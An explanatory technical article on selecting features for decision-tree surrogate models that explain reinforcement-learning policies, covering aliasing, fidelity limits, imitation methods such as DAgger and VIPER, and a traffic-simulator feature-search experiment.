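# Choosing input features for surrogate models that explain reinforcement-learning policies

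## Surrogate models of policies and the features they read

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The most capable agents choose their actions with neural networks, and people can tell little about why an agent acted as it did from the thousands or millions of numbers inside its network. A common remedy is to fit a simpler model that people can read, called a surrogate, to reproduce the agent's choices. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 34 works that build surrogates, 17 of which use a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

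The questions in such a tree are about features, which are quantities computed from the agent's situation, such as its speed or its distance from the nearest obstacle. The tree can use only the features on a list that somebody has to write.

### States, actions and return

Suppose a self-driving car is on a small road network where other cars join at junctions. At each moment the environment is in some state, which consists of the position and speed of every vehicle and the layout of the road. The car takes an action, perhaps one of five levels of acceleration from hard braking to full throttle. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. After each action the environment moves to a new state and the car receives a reward, for instance a point for every metre travelled and a large penalty for a crash. The return is the total reward the car collects while following a policy, often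 discounted so that later rewards count for less. The states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to another together form a Markov decision process.

A state is Markov if it carries as much information about the future as the complete history would. The best policy that uses only a Markov state therefore does as well as the best policy that uses the whole history (McGill University course notes, 2026). A list of the cars' positions without their speeds would not be Markov, because the same positions fit a car that is about to stop and a car that is about to speed through the junction. Anything computed from a Markov state may drop some of its information, and the best policy that uses only what remains is then not guaranteed to do as well.

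### From state to features to action

Papers call the policy that a surrogate imitates the expert, the oracle, the teacher or the black box; a neutral name is the target policy. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, who worked with a traffic simulator much like the example above, describe the imitation of a target policy as two steps. A function $\phi$ takes the state $s$ and returns a list of feature values $\phi(s)$. A readable model $\hat\pi$ then takes those values and returns an action. Given a record of states $s_t$ and the target's actions $a_t$, the task is to choose both functions so as to minimise

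$$\sum_t \ell\big(\hat\pi(\phi(s_t)),\, a_t\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how bad it is to predict one action when the target took another, and where both functions must be simple enough for a person to follow.

Bewley and his co-authors assume that the target policy also works in these two steps, with its own representation in between. A neural network transforms its input in stages, but none of them has to correspond to a quantity like "distance to the next junction".

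The second step has no access to $s$, so if two states have identical feature values, the surrogate must choose the same action in both, even if the target policy brakes in one and accelerates in the other. This is called aliasing.

Whether people can understand a surrogate also depends on its features. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) fitted trees to agents that play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, using 16 numbers that a neural network had extracted from the screen. One tree begins by checking whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. The rule is clear, but feature 12 means nothing to a player. Qian and Zhao list this problem among their method's limitations.

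### How a decision tree grows and shrinks

The standard method for growing a tree works from the top down. *Decision Trees*, part of the manual for the widely used software library scikit-learn, describes each candidate split as one feature and one threshold, which divide the recorded data into cases at or below the threshold and cases above it. The algorithm tries the candidates, keeps the split that leaves the two sides least mixed, and repeats the process on each side.

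The Gini impurity, $H = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, is a common measure of how mixed a set of actions is, where $p_k$ is the share of cases with action $k$. Suppose the target policy brakes in 40 of 100 recorded moments and holds its speed in the other 60. The impurity is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Suppose also that splitting on whether the next junction lies within 20 metres puts 36 braking moments and 4 others on the near side, and 4 braking moments and 56 others on the far side. The impurities of the two sides are 0.18 and about 0.12, and their average, weighted by size, is about 0.15. If the best split on the car's own speed only lowers the impurity to 0.46, the tree splits on junction distance first.

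If the feature list omits the distance to the junction, the decision tree splits on speed instead, and the fitting procedure gives no sign that a far better split existed.

Gini impurity treats all wrong actions alike, but for a car, braking lightly instead of hard is a smaller error than applying full throttle. Bewley and colleagues therefore weight each pair of actions by the loss $\ell$, which they set to the difference between the two acceleration levels.

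This way of growing a tree is greedy because it takes the best split at each node without looking ahead. Finding the best possible tree is computationally intractable in general, so practical algorithms choose splits greedily and are not guaranteed to find it. This is a particular problem when an action depends on two features in combination and neither is informative alone, because a greedy algorithm may find no gain in splitting on either.

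Left to run until every leaf contains a single action, the algorithm produces a huge tree that has memorised accidents of the data. Pruning cuts it back. The usual method scores a tree $T$ by

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|\widetilde T|,$$

where $R(T)$ is its error on the training data, $|\widetilde T|$ is its number of leaves and $\alpha$ is the price of a leaf. As $\alpha$ rises, the branch that buys the least accuracy per extra leaf goes first, then the next weakest, until only the root remains. This yields a sequence of ever smaller trees from which the researcher picks one. Bewley and colleagues keep as their feature set whichever features the chosen tree still uses, so that pruning the tree shortens the feature list as well.

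Even a pruned tree may be too big to understand as a whole. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted trees to policies for small teams of drones. At a depth of 15 questions, each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes. A person could follow any single decision through such a tree in at most 15 steps, but would be unlikely to read the whole tree. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure these two kinds of readability separately. They use the time a policy takes to compute one action as a proxy for the first, and the size of the written-out program as a proxy for the second.

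### Gathering the training data

The simplest way to get training data is to record what the target policy does as it drives. Fitting the surrogate to this record is called behaviour cloning. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019), which fits fast imitations of slow driving policies, describes it as ordinary supervised learning from a dataset collected in advance.

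The record covers only the states that the target policy visits, so a surrogate that makes one mistake may land in a state unlike anything in its training data, make another mistake there, and drift further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if an imitator errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the target's own states, its extra loss over $T$ steps can reach $T^2\epsilon$, because there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake and each can affect up to $T$ steps.

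Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The first round is behaviour cloning. In each later round, the surrogate chooses the actions, the target policy labels every state the surrogate reached with the action it would have taken there, and the algorithm fits a new surrogate to all the labelled states collected so far. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a kart-racing game in which bad steering sends the kart off a floating track. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds.

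VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced for decision trees, adds a weight to each state. Let $V(s)$ be the return that the target policy can expect from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then carries on as usual. VIPER resamples the pooled data in proportion to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

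the loss from the worst possible action. On an empty straight road this number is small, since any acceleration will do. Where another car is about to enter a junction it is large, and the tree spends its branches there. On the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues got a perfect score from a VIPER tree of 769 nodes, where DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance.

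The choice of method matters more for some tasks than for others. Kohler and colleagues used variants of these three methods to fit roughly 40,000 small policies to trained networks. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on simple control tasks and simulated robots, while the VIPER-style weighting did best on Atari games.

None of the three methods touches the feature list. The Pong result shows how easily this escapes notice: the target network worked from screen images, but the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, which the researchers had extracted beforehand. The guarantee that Ross and colleagues prove for DAgger contains the same limit in mathematical form. It bounds the surrogate's error by the error of the best model in the permitted class, plus a term that shrinks with training, and a poor feature set makes even the best model in the class bad. (Strictly,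 the proof needs assumptions that decision trees do not meet, but more data cannot rescue a tree from missing information either.)

### Fidelity and return

There are two obvious ways to score the result. One is to run the surrogate in the environment and add up its return. The other is fidelity, the share of states in which surrogate and target policy choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi(\phi(s)) = \pi(s)\},$$

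where $\pi$ is the target policy and $S$ is a set of test states.

The share of states in which a surrogate matches its agent is often a poor guide to how well the surrogate plays. In Qian and Zhao's experiments, a surrogate for one Ms. Pac-Man agent matched it in 82.9% of states but played badly, while a tree for a Road Runner agent matched it in only 54.7% and scored slightly higher than the agent.

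Fidelity counts every disagreement between a surrogate and its target policy equally, no matter how much reward is lost. Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor. Near the left end, a side passage leads to a reward of $T$, the number of time steps allowed, and at the right end there is a reward just short of $T$. The target policy walks left and turns into the passage. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the target at every step except the one where it should turn, but earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, yet earns nearly the maximum reward.

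A surrogate can also earn a perfect return while behaving differently from its target policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that kept a pole balanced on a cart for all 1,000 steps in all 50 runs. The target policy varies the force smoothly, but the tree flips rapidly between a few fixed levels.

*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) points out that fidelity also depends on which states are in $S$. They may be the states that the target policy visits, the states that the surrogate visits when it drives, or states selected because they matter for a particular question. This choice can determine whether the score reveals a missing feature. If only 5% of recorded states are near a junction, a surrogate that gets half of them wrong loses 2.5 percentage points of average fidelity,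 but it scores 50% when tested only near junctions.

### Building a readable agent or interpreting an existing one

Bewley's main argument is that researchers conflate two projects with different aims. The first is to build a readable agent that will do the job itself. Only return matters here, and the neural network is a means of building the agent that can be discarded afterwards. In the second, the network stays in use and the surrogate is a tool for studying it. The surrogate is therefore judged by its fidelity, and Bewley sees no reason to run it in the environment at all. Outperforming the target is a success in the first project, but in the second it is a problem because it conceals the target's faults. For example, a surrogate that brakes in time at junctions misrepresents a policy that brakes too late, even though it drives better.

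Bewley criticises the VIPER paper for, as he reads it, training a tree to match the network on the states that the tree itself visits, and then using the tree to prove properties of the network, which may encounter different states. That seems a little harsh, as Bastani and colleagues mostly present the tree as the controller to deploy. But one of their results shows that a finding about the tree need not hold for the network. A 31-node tree for a toy version of Pong scored perfectly in testing, but a formal check found a starting position from which it could miss the ball. The original network did not have that fault. Farooq and Iqbal tested whether their findings carried over to the networks. They verified safety properties on their drone trees, then simulated the original networks and found that the probabilities differed by less than 0.6 percentage points.

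Which features are necessary depends on whether the goal is to build a readable agent or to interpret an existing policy. For a readable agent, a feature is necessary if no policy can earn a good return without it. For interpretation, a feature is necessary if the target policy's actions depend on it, even if the dependence serves no purpose. Suppose the car slows down whenever the vehicle behind it comes close, a habit left over from training that gains it nothing. A surrogate that explains this driver needs the gap behind the car as a feature, even though a new driver could be built without it. Conversely, if the target policy ignores junctions, a faithful surrogate doesn't need them as features, and a surrogate that slowed for them would hide a dangerous defect.

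### Who chooses the features

In most of this work a researcher writes the feature list by hand, and the choice of features can greatly affect fidelity. When Farooq and Iqbal gave their trees the drones' raw observations, 14 numbers for position, velocity and local sensing, fidelity was 78.2%. With 50 features they designed themselves, it was 97.9%. Part of the gain probably came from new information, since the drones also act on messages from their neighbours, which only the designed list includes. The rest would come from putting the same information into a more usable form, such as the distance to the nearest target. The comparison changes both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

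In that case, the low score showed that something was wrong. A feature list that yields 95% looks complete, but the missing 5% may all be at the junctions. Whoever writes the list is guessing what the target policy responds to, which is what the surrogate was supposed to reveal. So it matters how a wrong guess affects the explanation, whether the usual scores would reveal it, and whether an automatic method can choose better features.

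## What a feature set can and cannot carry

If a surrogate lacks a feature that the target policy uses, its fidelity has a limit that more data and bigger models cannot raise. A short calculation gives this limit and shows where the errors must occur.

### The fidelity ceiling

Suppose a surrogate for the self-driving car takes two features as inputs, the car's speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. In 30% of the moments when the speed is 10 metres per second and the gap is 25 metres, a junction is near and the target policy brakes. In the other 70%, it holds its speed. The surrogate must output the same action for all these moments, so it agrees with the target 30% of the time if it brakes and 70% if it holds. Even a neural network with a billion parameters could not exceed 70% agreement on these moments using the same two features.

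Each combination of feature values defines a group like this one. The best that any deterministic surrogate can do is to choose the commonest action in every group, which gives a fidelity of

$$F^*(\phi) = \sum_x P(\phi(s)=x)\,\max_a P(\pi(s)=a \mid \phi(s)=x).$$

Here $x$ runs over the possible lists of feature values, and the probabilities are shares of the test states. The formula averages the share of the most common action in each group, weighted by group size.

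If groups with this 30/70 split make up 40% of all states, and speed and gap fully determine the action in the other 60%, the surrogate can match the policy in at most 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.88 of states. The remaining 12% are all near junctions, and the surrogate is wrong in every one of them. A reader of its rules would conclude that at 10 metres per second, with 25 metres of clear road, this car never brakes for a junction.

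Choosing at random does not help. A surrogate that brakes with probability 0.3 agrees with the target in 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the group, while one that always holds agrees in 70%. Yet some common training methods produce this mixture. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that an imitator trained with the usual loss for predicting probabilities learns the teacher's average behaviour over all the states it cannot tell apart. In their example, the teacher sees a goal at one end of a corridor and walks straight to it, but the imitator sees only a few squares ahead. The best imitator steps left or right with equal probability until it comes near an end. A model that predicts acceleration as a number has a similar problem. If trained on squared error, it learns to brake gently in the whole group, which the target never does.

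Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) state in *RAIL* that if aliased states occur with nonzero probability, the lowest achievable imitation loss is above zero. The loss can reach zero if the imitator's observation captures everything in the teacher's observation that affects the action. For a surrogate, the rest of the state must not help predict the target's action once the feature values are known. Whether a feature set is complete therefore depends on the target policy.

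Which states the surrogate gets wrong depends on the data. If a junction is near in 60% of the group's states, the best surrogate brakes throughout the group and makes its errors on the open road. Weighting the states, as VIPER does, can have the same effect. If only 30% of the states are near a junction but each counts ten times as much as an open-road state, the total weight is 3 for braking and 0.7 against. The resulting tree probably drives more safely, but it describes a car that brakes on an empty road for no reason.

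### Absent information and inexpressible information

The ceiling applies to every model that uses these features. A small tree may perform well below it, because some of the information in the features can require a larger tree to use.

Suppose speed and gap both run from 0 to 1 after scaling, all combinations are equally common, and the car brakes whenever the gap is smaller than the speed. These two features determine the action, so the ceiling is 100%. But an ordinary tree compares one feature with one threshold at a time, so it can only approximate the diagonal boundary between braking and holding with a staircase. A tree that cuts the speed range into eight equal strips, with a separate gap threshold in each, has 16 leaves and errs in about 3% of cases. Halving that error takes twice as many leaves. If the list also includes the gap minus the speed, the tree needs only one split. This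 third feature adds no information, since it can be computed from the other two, but it lets a small tree represent the rule exactly. Relational features can therefore be worth including even when the list contains all the raw positions and speeds.

Bewley and colleagues ran into this limit in their traffic simulator. One of the two driving policies they imitated includes a proportional controller, which adjusts the car's speed in proportion to an error. No finite tree can reproduce this controller exactly, and they attribute the shortfall in their trees' accuracy, which levelled off at about 97.5%, to it. They may well be right, but this policy also depends on more of the nearby vehicles than the other one does, so information missing from their features could explain part of the remaining 2.5%.

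The same thing happens with neural networks that are too small. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate experts on four simple control tasks. The experts had two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the learners had two hidden layers of between 2 and 64 units each. Behaviour cloning and DAgger both performed well at full width, but their returns fell as the learners got smaller, even though the inputs stayed the same.

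The total error of a tree therefore splits into two parts:

$$1 - F_{\text{tree}} = \big(1 - F^*\big) + \big(F^* - F_{\text{tree}}\big).$$

Part of the tree's error comes from information missing from the features, and only a new feature can reduce that part. The rest comes from information the tree fails to use, which a larger tree, a better fitting method or a more convenient form of the same features can reduce.

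Fitting a flexible model, such as a large neural network or an ensemble of hundreds of trees, to the same features helps estimate how much of a surrogate tree's error comes from missing information and how much from the tree's own limits. If the tree agrees with the target policy in 88% of states and the flexible model in 99%, the features contain the information but the tree cannot express it. If both stop at 88%, the information is probably absent. The scores have to come from states outside the training data. When features are real numbers, hardly any two recorded states have identical values, so a flexible model can memorise its training set and score 100% there whatever the features leave out.

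A high score on fresh states is good evidence that the features contain the information, but a low score is weaker evidence that they don't, because the flexible model may have been trained poorly or on too little data. A target policy that acts partly at random, or that remembers earlier events, also lowers the highest score the model can reach. Fitting the same model to the full state is a useful check. If it also scores low there, the feature list is not the only problem.

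Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees don't show how much of the gain from the designed features depended on information missing from the drones' 14 raw numbers. This test would give a rough estimate by fitting a large network to those numbers.

Weihs and colleagues build a similar test into training. Their method, ADVISOR, trains an auxiliary network to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations alone. The student imitates the teacher in states where the prediction is close to the teacher's action, and learns mainly from reward elsewhere. Checking a surrogate also requires a state-by-state comparison. Marking the flexible model's errors on a road map would show them clustered around junctions, even if nobody had thought of junctions when writing the feature list.

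### What merging states costs in return

Reinforcement-learning theorists call a function that merges states a state abstraction, and a feature set is one example. They mostly ask how much return the merging costs. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, start from $Q^*(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. They allow $\phi$ to merge two states only if every action is worth nearly the same in both:

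$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; |Q^*(s_1,a)-Q^*(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

They then solve the simplified problem in which each group of merged states counts as a single state, and run the resulting policy in the original environment. From any starting state, it loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the optimal policy, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now.

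The proof has three parts. First, the action values in the simplified problem differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because an error of up to $\varepsilon$ can enter at every time step and later errors are discounted. Second, an action that looks best in the simplified problem is worse than the truly best one by at most twice that amount, since the simplified problem may overestimate the first action's value and underestimate the second's. Third, the agent may make such a choice at every time step, so adding up the discounted losses divides the bound by $1-\gamma$ once more.

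With exact merging, $\varepsilon = 0$ and nothing is lost, but the guarantee weakens very quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. For $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the loss is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, twice the largest possible return of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Abel and colleagues point out that the bound means nothing once it reaches the largest possible return. For $\gamma = 0.9$, this happens at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. To guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of the largest possible return, the action values of merged states would have to agree to within 0.005. For $\gamma = 0.99$, both limits on $\varepsilon$ are ten times smaller.

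A feature set without junctions cannot meet these conditions. Full throttle has a high value on an open road and a very low value when another car is about to pull out, so $\varepsilon$ is close to the whole range of returns. One such pair of states is enough, because $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference over all merged pairs, however rare. The bound can be useful for comparing feature sets even when it is too large to guarantee anything. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) use it to choose concepts in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*.

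A large $\varepsilon$ doesn't prove that a feature set is bad, either. Two stretches of empty road, one near the start of a drive and one near the end, have very different values, but the right action is the same on both, so merging them doesn't harm the surrogate.

In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman show that the features needed depend on what merging states must preserve. States in their small grid world have X and Y coordinates, a colour and a counter. Preserving the value of every action requires X, Y and the colour, because the penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour. Preserving the best action and its value requires only X and Y, and preserving the best action alone requires only X. A surrogate for an agent that always takes the best action could therefore use X as its only feature.

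A short feature list that is enough for a surrogate may be useless for training an agent from scratch. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) describes a task with four states, two variables X and Y, and two actions. One optimal policy depends on X alone, but an agent that sees only X and learns by trial and error fails to learn it. When X is 0, one action gives a larger immediate reward and the other leads to a better state. Without Y, both actions seem to lead to the same state, so the agent chooses the larger immediate reward. A surrogate avoids this problem because it copies actions from a policy that has already solved the task.

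### How errors grow over an episode

The fidelity ceiling counts errors one state at a time, while the target drives. If the surrogate drives instead, one error can lead to others. The quadratic bound of Ross and colleagues, $T^2\epsilon$ for an error rate of $\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra loss really does grow this way. They also prove a milder bound. Measure $\epsilon$ on the states that the surrogate itself visits, and suppose that a single wrong action, with the target in control from then on, costs at most $u$. The extra loss is then at most

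$$u\,T\,\epsilon.$$

In the proof, the surrogate chooses the actions for the first part of an episode and the target chooses them for the rest. The surrogate's part then grows one step at a time, and each added step contributes at most $u$ times the probability that the two disagree at that step.

In the junction example the error rate is 0.12. Over 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, $T^2\epsilon$ is 1,200, which is uninformative because the total cannot exceed 100. If the target could correct any mistake at a cost of 2, the milder bound would be 24. But missing a junction may cause a crash that incurs costs for the rest of the drive, so $u$ can be almost as large as $T$, which makes the milder bound about as loose as the quadratic one. Suppose each missed braking carries a 5% risk of a crash, independently of the others. A drive with 20 of them ends in a crash with probability $1 -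 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The same fidelity of 88% would be harmless if the errors were slight differences in speed on an open road.

More recent theory has weakened the case against behaviour cloning, but under an assumption that fails when a feature is missing. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises an imitator more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the expert's action. It shows that the number of recorded episodes needed does not have to grow with episode length, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range. Experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game support this result. The analysis mainly concerns the case in which the class of permitted models includes the expert's policy. Where aliasing occurs, no model that uses only those features can match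 the target's policy, however large the class.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens without that assumption, and mention missing observations as one way it can fail. They measure the distance between two policies by comparing the whole episodes each produces. In their examples, the permitted class contains a policy close to the expert, but behaviour cloning picks one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor proportional to episode length. Any method that minimises a sum of per-step losses can suffer this growth, including methods that query the expert during training, as DAgger does. The growth is avoidable in principle, but they give evidence that no fast algorithm avoids it in general. An incomplete feature set can therefore rule out a perfect surrogate, and may also lead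 the fitting procedure to miss the best imperfect one.

Errors can be worse with continuous actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that in some continuous control problems errors grow exponentially and no change to the learning procedure prevents this.

All these results describe worst cases for surrogates that take control. A surrogate that only explains the target's next action stays on the target's path, so its errors do not build up, but they can if somebody uses the surrogate to predict where the car will be 50 steps later.

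### Acting well and reproducing a policy

The features needed for a good return and those needed for a faithful surrogate differ even in Jong and Stone's four-state task. Two actions tie in one of the states, so besides the optimal policy that ignores Y, there is another that depends on it. If training produces that second policy, a faithful surrogate needs Y even though no reward depends on it. When Jong and Stone ran a standard learning algorithm on the task, the learned values did make Y look necessary.

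Viano and colleagues use the difference in a method for building agents, called OVI. Like DAgger, OVI collects the expert's actions along the learner's own path, but it fits a model of how much each action is worth instead of which action the expert takes. This can be far easier. In one of their constructions, the observations contain noise that affects neither the rewards nor what happens next, but the expert's actions depend on it. A value model with two dimensions is enough there, while a class of policies that includes every possible expert has to be exponentially large. In the experiments with progressively smaller networks, OVI still performed well with layers only two units wide.

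OVI would be a bad choice for explaining the expert. In a synthetic test, its return soon caught up with the expert's, but its behaviour got no closer to the expert's. DAgger took much longer to reach a good return, but its behaviour did move closer to the expert's. Anyone who judged the two by return would pick OVI, which reveals less about the expert.

Weihs and colleagues describe an agent that faces four doors. The first opens with a long code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and the good door changes from episode to episode. The teacher can see which door is good and always opens it. An imitator without this information picks one of the three at random, so it agrees with the teacher a third of the time and has an average return of −2/3. An agent that learns the code gets a return of 1 every time and never agrees with the teacher.

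The best policy for a limited set of features may involve actions that the target never takes. Mammadov and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which the teacher sees all the squares around it and the student sees only the three in front. The student has to turn to see the other squares, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it already sees them. Their remedy is to train the teacher from the start on information that the student can also recover. This is useful for building a readable agent but not for interpreting an existing one, because it replaces the policy that needed explaining.

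A feature may also matter in only one part of a task. Jong and Stone analysed a simulated taxi that collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The destination does not affect the best action until the passenger is on board. If most of the test states come from before the pick-up, a surrogate without the destination will score well even though it cannot predict where the taxi should take the passenger.

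### When the layout never changes

A surrogate sometimes needs no feature for junctions. If every recorded drive takes place on the same road network, the car's position determines its distance to each junction. A tree with the car's coordinates among its features can learn to brake between 292 and 312 metres along the road. This rule works perfectly if the junction is at 312 metres, because the thresholds encode the junction's location.

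Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that every two-dimensional maze with $k$ rectangular obstacles has a decision tree that reads only the agent's coordinates, always takes a shortest route to the goal, and has a depth that grows only with the logarithm of $k$. In $d$ dimensions, the depth is of order $\log k + 2^d$. To build the tree, they extend the edges of the obstacles into lines across the whole maze, which divides it into rectangles. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines. It then compares the routes through the corners of that rectangle and sends the agent toward the corner on the shortest one. Repeating this at each corner brings the agent to the goal.

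The tree stores the obstacles' positions as fixed numbers. In one example, an obstacle lies between the vertical lines at 3 and 6, so the tree tests whether the horizontal coordinate is below 3 or below 6. If the obstacle moves two units to the right, these tests stay the same, and the tree still steers around the old position. The theorem guarantees a small tree for each maze, but each maze needs its own tree.

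The distance to the next junction depends on position and the layout. While the layout is fixed, position alone determines the distance, so no aliasing occurs. Once the layout varies, two states can have the same position but a junction ahead in one and open road in the other. This lowers the ceiling on the surrogate's fidelity, even though the features and the target policy haven't changed.

To find out whether a feature set carries information about the layout, researchers need to test the surrogate on layouts it was not trained on. If the test states come from the same map as the training states, a flexible model can pass by learning that map from the coordinates.

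Two robotics studies show that what an agent learns in one place may not carry over to another, though neither involves surrogates. *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that policies trained in a single layout of walls succeeded in over 90% of trials there but did worse in more complex layouts. A policy trained on several layouts succeeded in about 95% of trials in three layouts that were not in its training. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot agent that stores notes from earlier attempts. On tasks with a single layout, such as inserting a peg, it succeeded by moving to stored coordinates. In an unfamiliar kitchen-style task, none of its 24 arm movements came within a centimetre of a stored position, and it worked from general lessons instead.

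The navigation result raises a further problem for interpretation, because the target policy may itself have learned the map. Suppose it trained on one road network and brakes 20 metres before the junction at 312 metres. It may be responding to the junction, or it may have learned to brake at 292 metres. A surrogate that uses distance to the junction and one that uses position would both have perfect fidelity on that network, but they would give different explanations. If the policy memorised the position, the junction explanation is wrong and hides the fact that the car would drive straight through a junction anywhere else. Moving the junction in the simulator and observing where the car brakes can show which explanation is right, whereas more recordings from the same roads would fit both.

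## The traffic experiment in which junctions were left out

For most agents, nobody knows which features the target policy uses, so nobody can measure how much the wrong features harm a surrogate model. Bewley and colleagues wrote the target policies for their traffic simulator themselves, so they knew exactly which quantities one of these policies responds to. They could then compare trees given those quantities with a tree given a plausible feature list that left out junctions. The experiment is small, and they presented it at a workshop in September 2020 as initial results.

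### Searching for features and tree together

Bewley and colleagues search for the feature function $\phi$ and the tree $\hat\pi$ together, minimising the total imitation loss. They choose $\phi$ from a set $\Phi$ and $\hat\pi$ from a set $\Pi$, where every member of both sets must be understandable to people. Restricting the features matters as much as restricting the policy. If $\phi$ could be any function, it could be the target policy itself. The tree could then output the target's action directly from a single feature, and the loss would be zero even though the tree explained nothing about the policy.

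The method uses decision trees for $\Pi$. To generate $\Phi$, the researcher lists a few elementary operations rather than the features themselves, and a program combines these operations in every valid way, up to a maximum depth. The researcher therefore has to know what kinds of object matter on a road, but not which exact quantities the target policy computes from them. The method needs a record of full states and actions, but not rewards or access to the inside of the policy.

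### Eight operations and 308 candidates

The traffic simulator has eight operations.

| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| pos | a vehicle or a junction | its position |
| speed | a vehicle | its speed |
| fj | a vehicle | the next junction in front of it |
| fa | a vehicle or a junction | the next vehicle in front of it |
| ba | a vehicle or a junction | the next vehicle behind it |
| twin | a junction | the junction's other track position |
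| sep | two positions | the separation between them |
| sub | two speeds or two separations | the difference between them |

A junction consists of two track positions, one on each of the stretches of road that meet there, and twin switches from one to the other.

To build the distance from a car to the next junction, the program first applies fj to the car. The result is a junction, which is an object and not yet a number. Applying pos to the junction gives its position, say 312 metres along the track, and applying pos to the car gives 290 metres. Then sep takes the two positions and returns 22 metres. The finished feature is

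$$\mathrm{sep}\big(\mathrm{pos}(\text{car}),\ \mathrm{pos}(\mathrm{fj}(\text{car}))\big).$$

Each operation accepts only certain types of input, so the program never looks up the speed of a junction or subtracts a speed from a distance. Anyone can also translate a finished feature back into words, in this case "the separation between the car and the next junction in front of it".

Longer chains describe the rest of the traffic. Starting from the next junction (fj), the program can switch to the junction's position on the other road (twin), find the next vehicle behind that point (ba), take that vehicle's position (pos), measure its separation from the junction (sep), and subtract this from the car's own separation (sub). If the car is 22 metres from the junction and the other vehicle is 30 metres away, the result is −8, so the car is 8 metres closer. A driver needs this kind of comparison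 when two roads merge. This chain nests six operations. Bewley and colleagues set the maximum depth at six, so if each operation counts as one level, a limit of five would have excluded it.

At depth six, the program generates 308 candidate features. They include all six features of the target policy, but the vast majority of the others are irrelevant.

### An impurity measure that counts the size of an error

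To grow a tree on these candidates, Bewley and colleagues replace the Gini impurity with

$$I(n)=\sum_{a}\sum_{a'}P_n(a)\,P_n(a')\,\ell(a,a'),\qquad \ell(a,a')=|a-a'|,$$

where $P_n(a)$ is the share of cases at node $n$ in which the target took action $a$. Imagine drawing two cases at random from the node and using the action in one to predict the action in the other. $I(n)$ is the average loss of that prediction. If $\ell$ is 1 for any two different actions and 0 for identical ones, the formula becomes the Gini impurity.

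Suppose the five acceleration levels are numbered from 1 (hardest braking) to 5 (full throttle). A node with half its cases at level 4 and half at level 5 has a Gini impurity of 0.5, and so does a node with half at level 1 and half at level 5. With the loss $|a-a'|$, the first node's impurity is still 0.5, but the second's is 2.

This difference can change which feature the tree uses. Say 100 cases reach a node: 30 at level 1 (hard braking), 30 at level 4 (gentle acceleration) and 40 at level 5 (full throttle). Splitting on the distance to the junction isolates the hard braking, while splitting on the car's own speed isolates the full throttle. The average Gini impurity after the split is 0.34 for junction distance and 0.30 for speed, so the algorithm would choose speed. With $|a-a'|$ the averages are 0.34 and 0.90, because the speed split leaves hard braking and gentle acceleration together,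 so the algorithm would choose junction distance instead.

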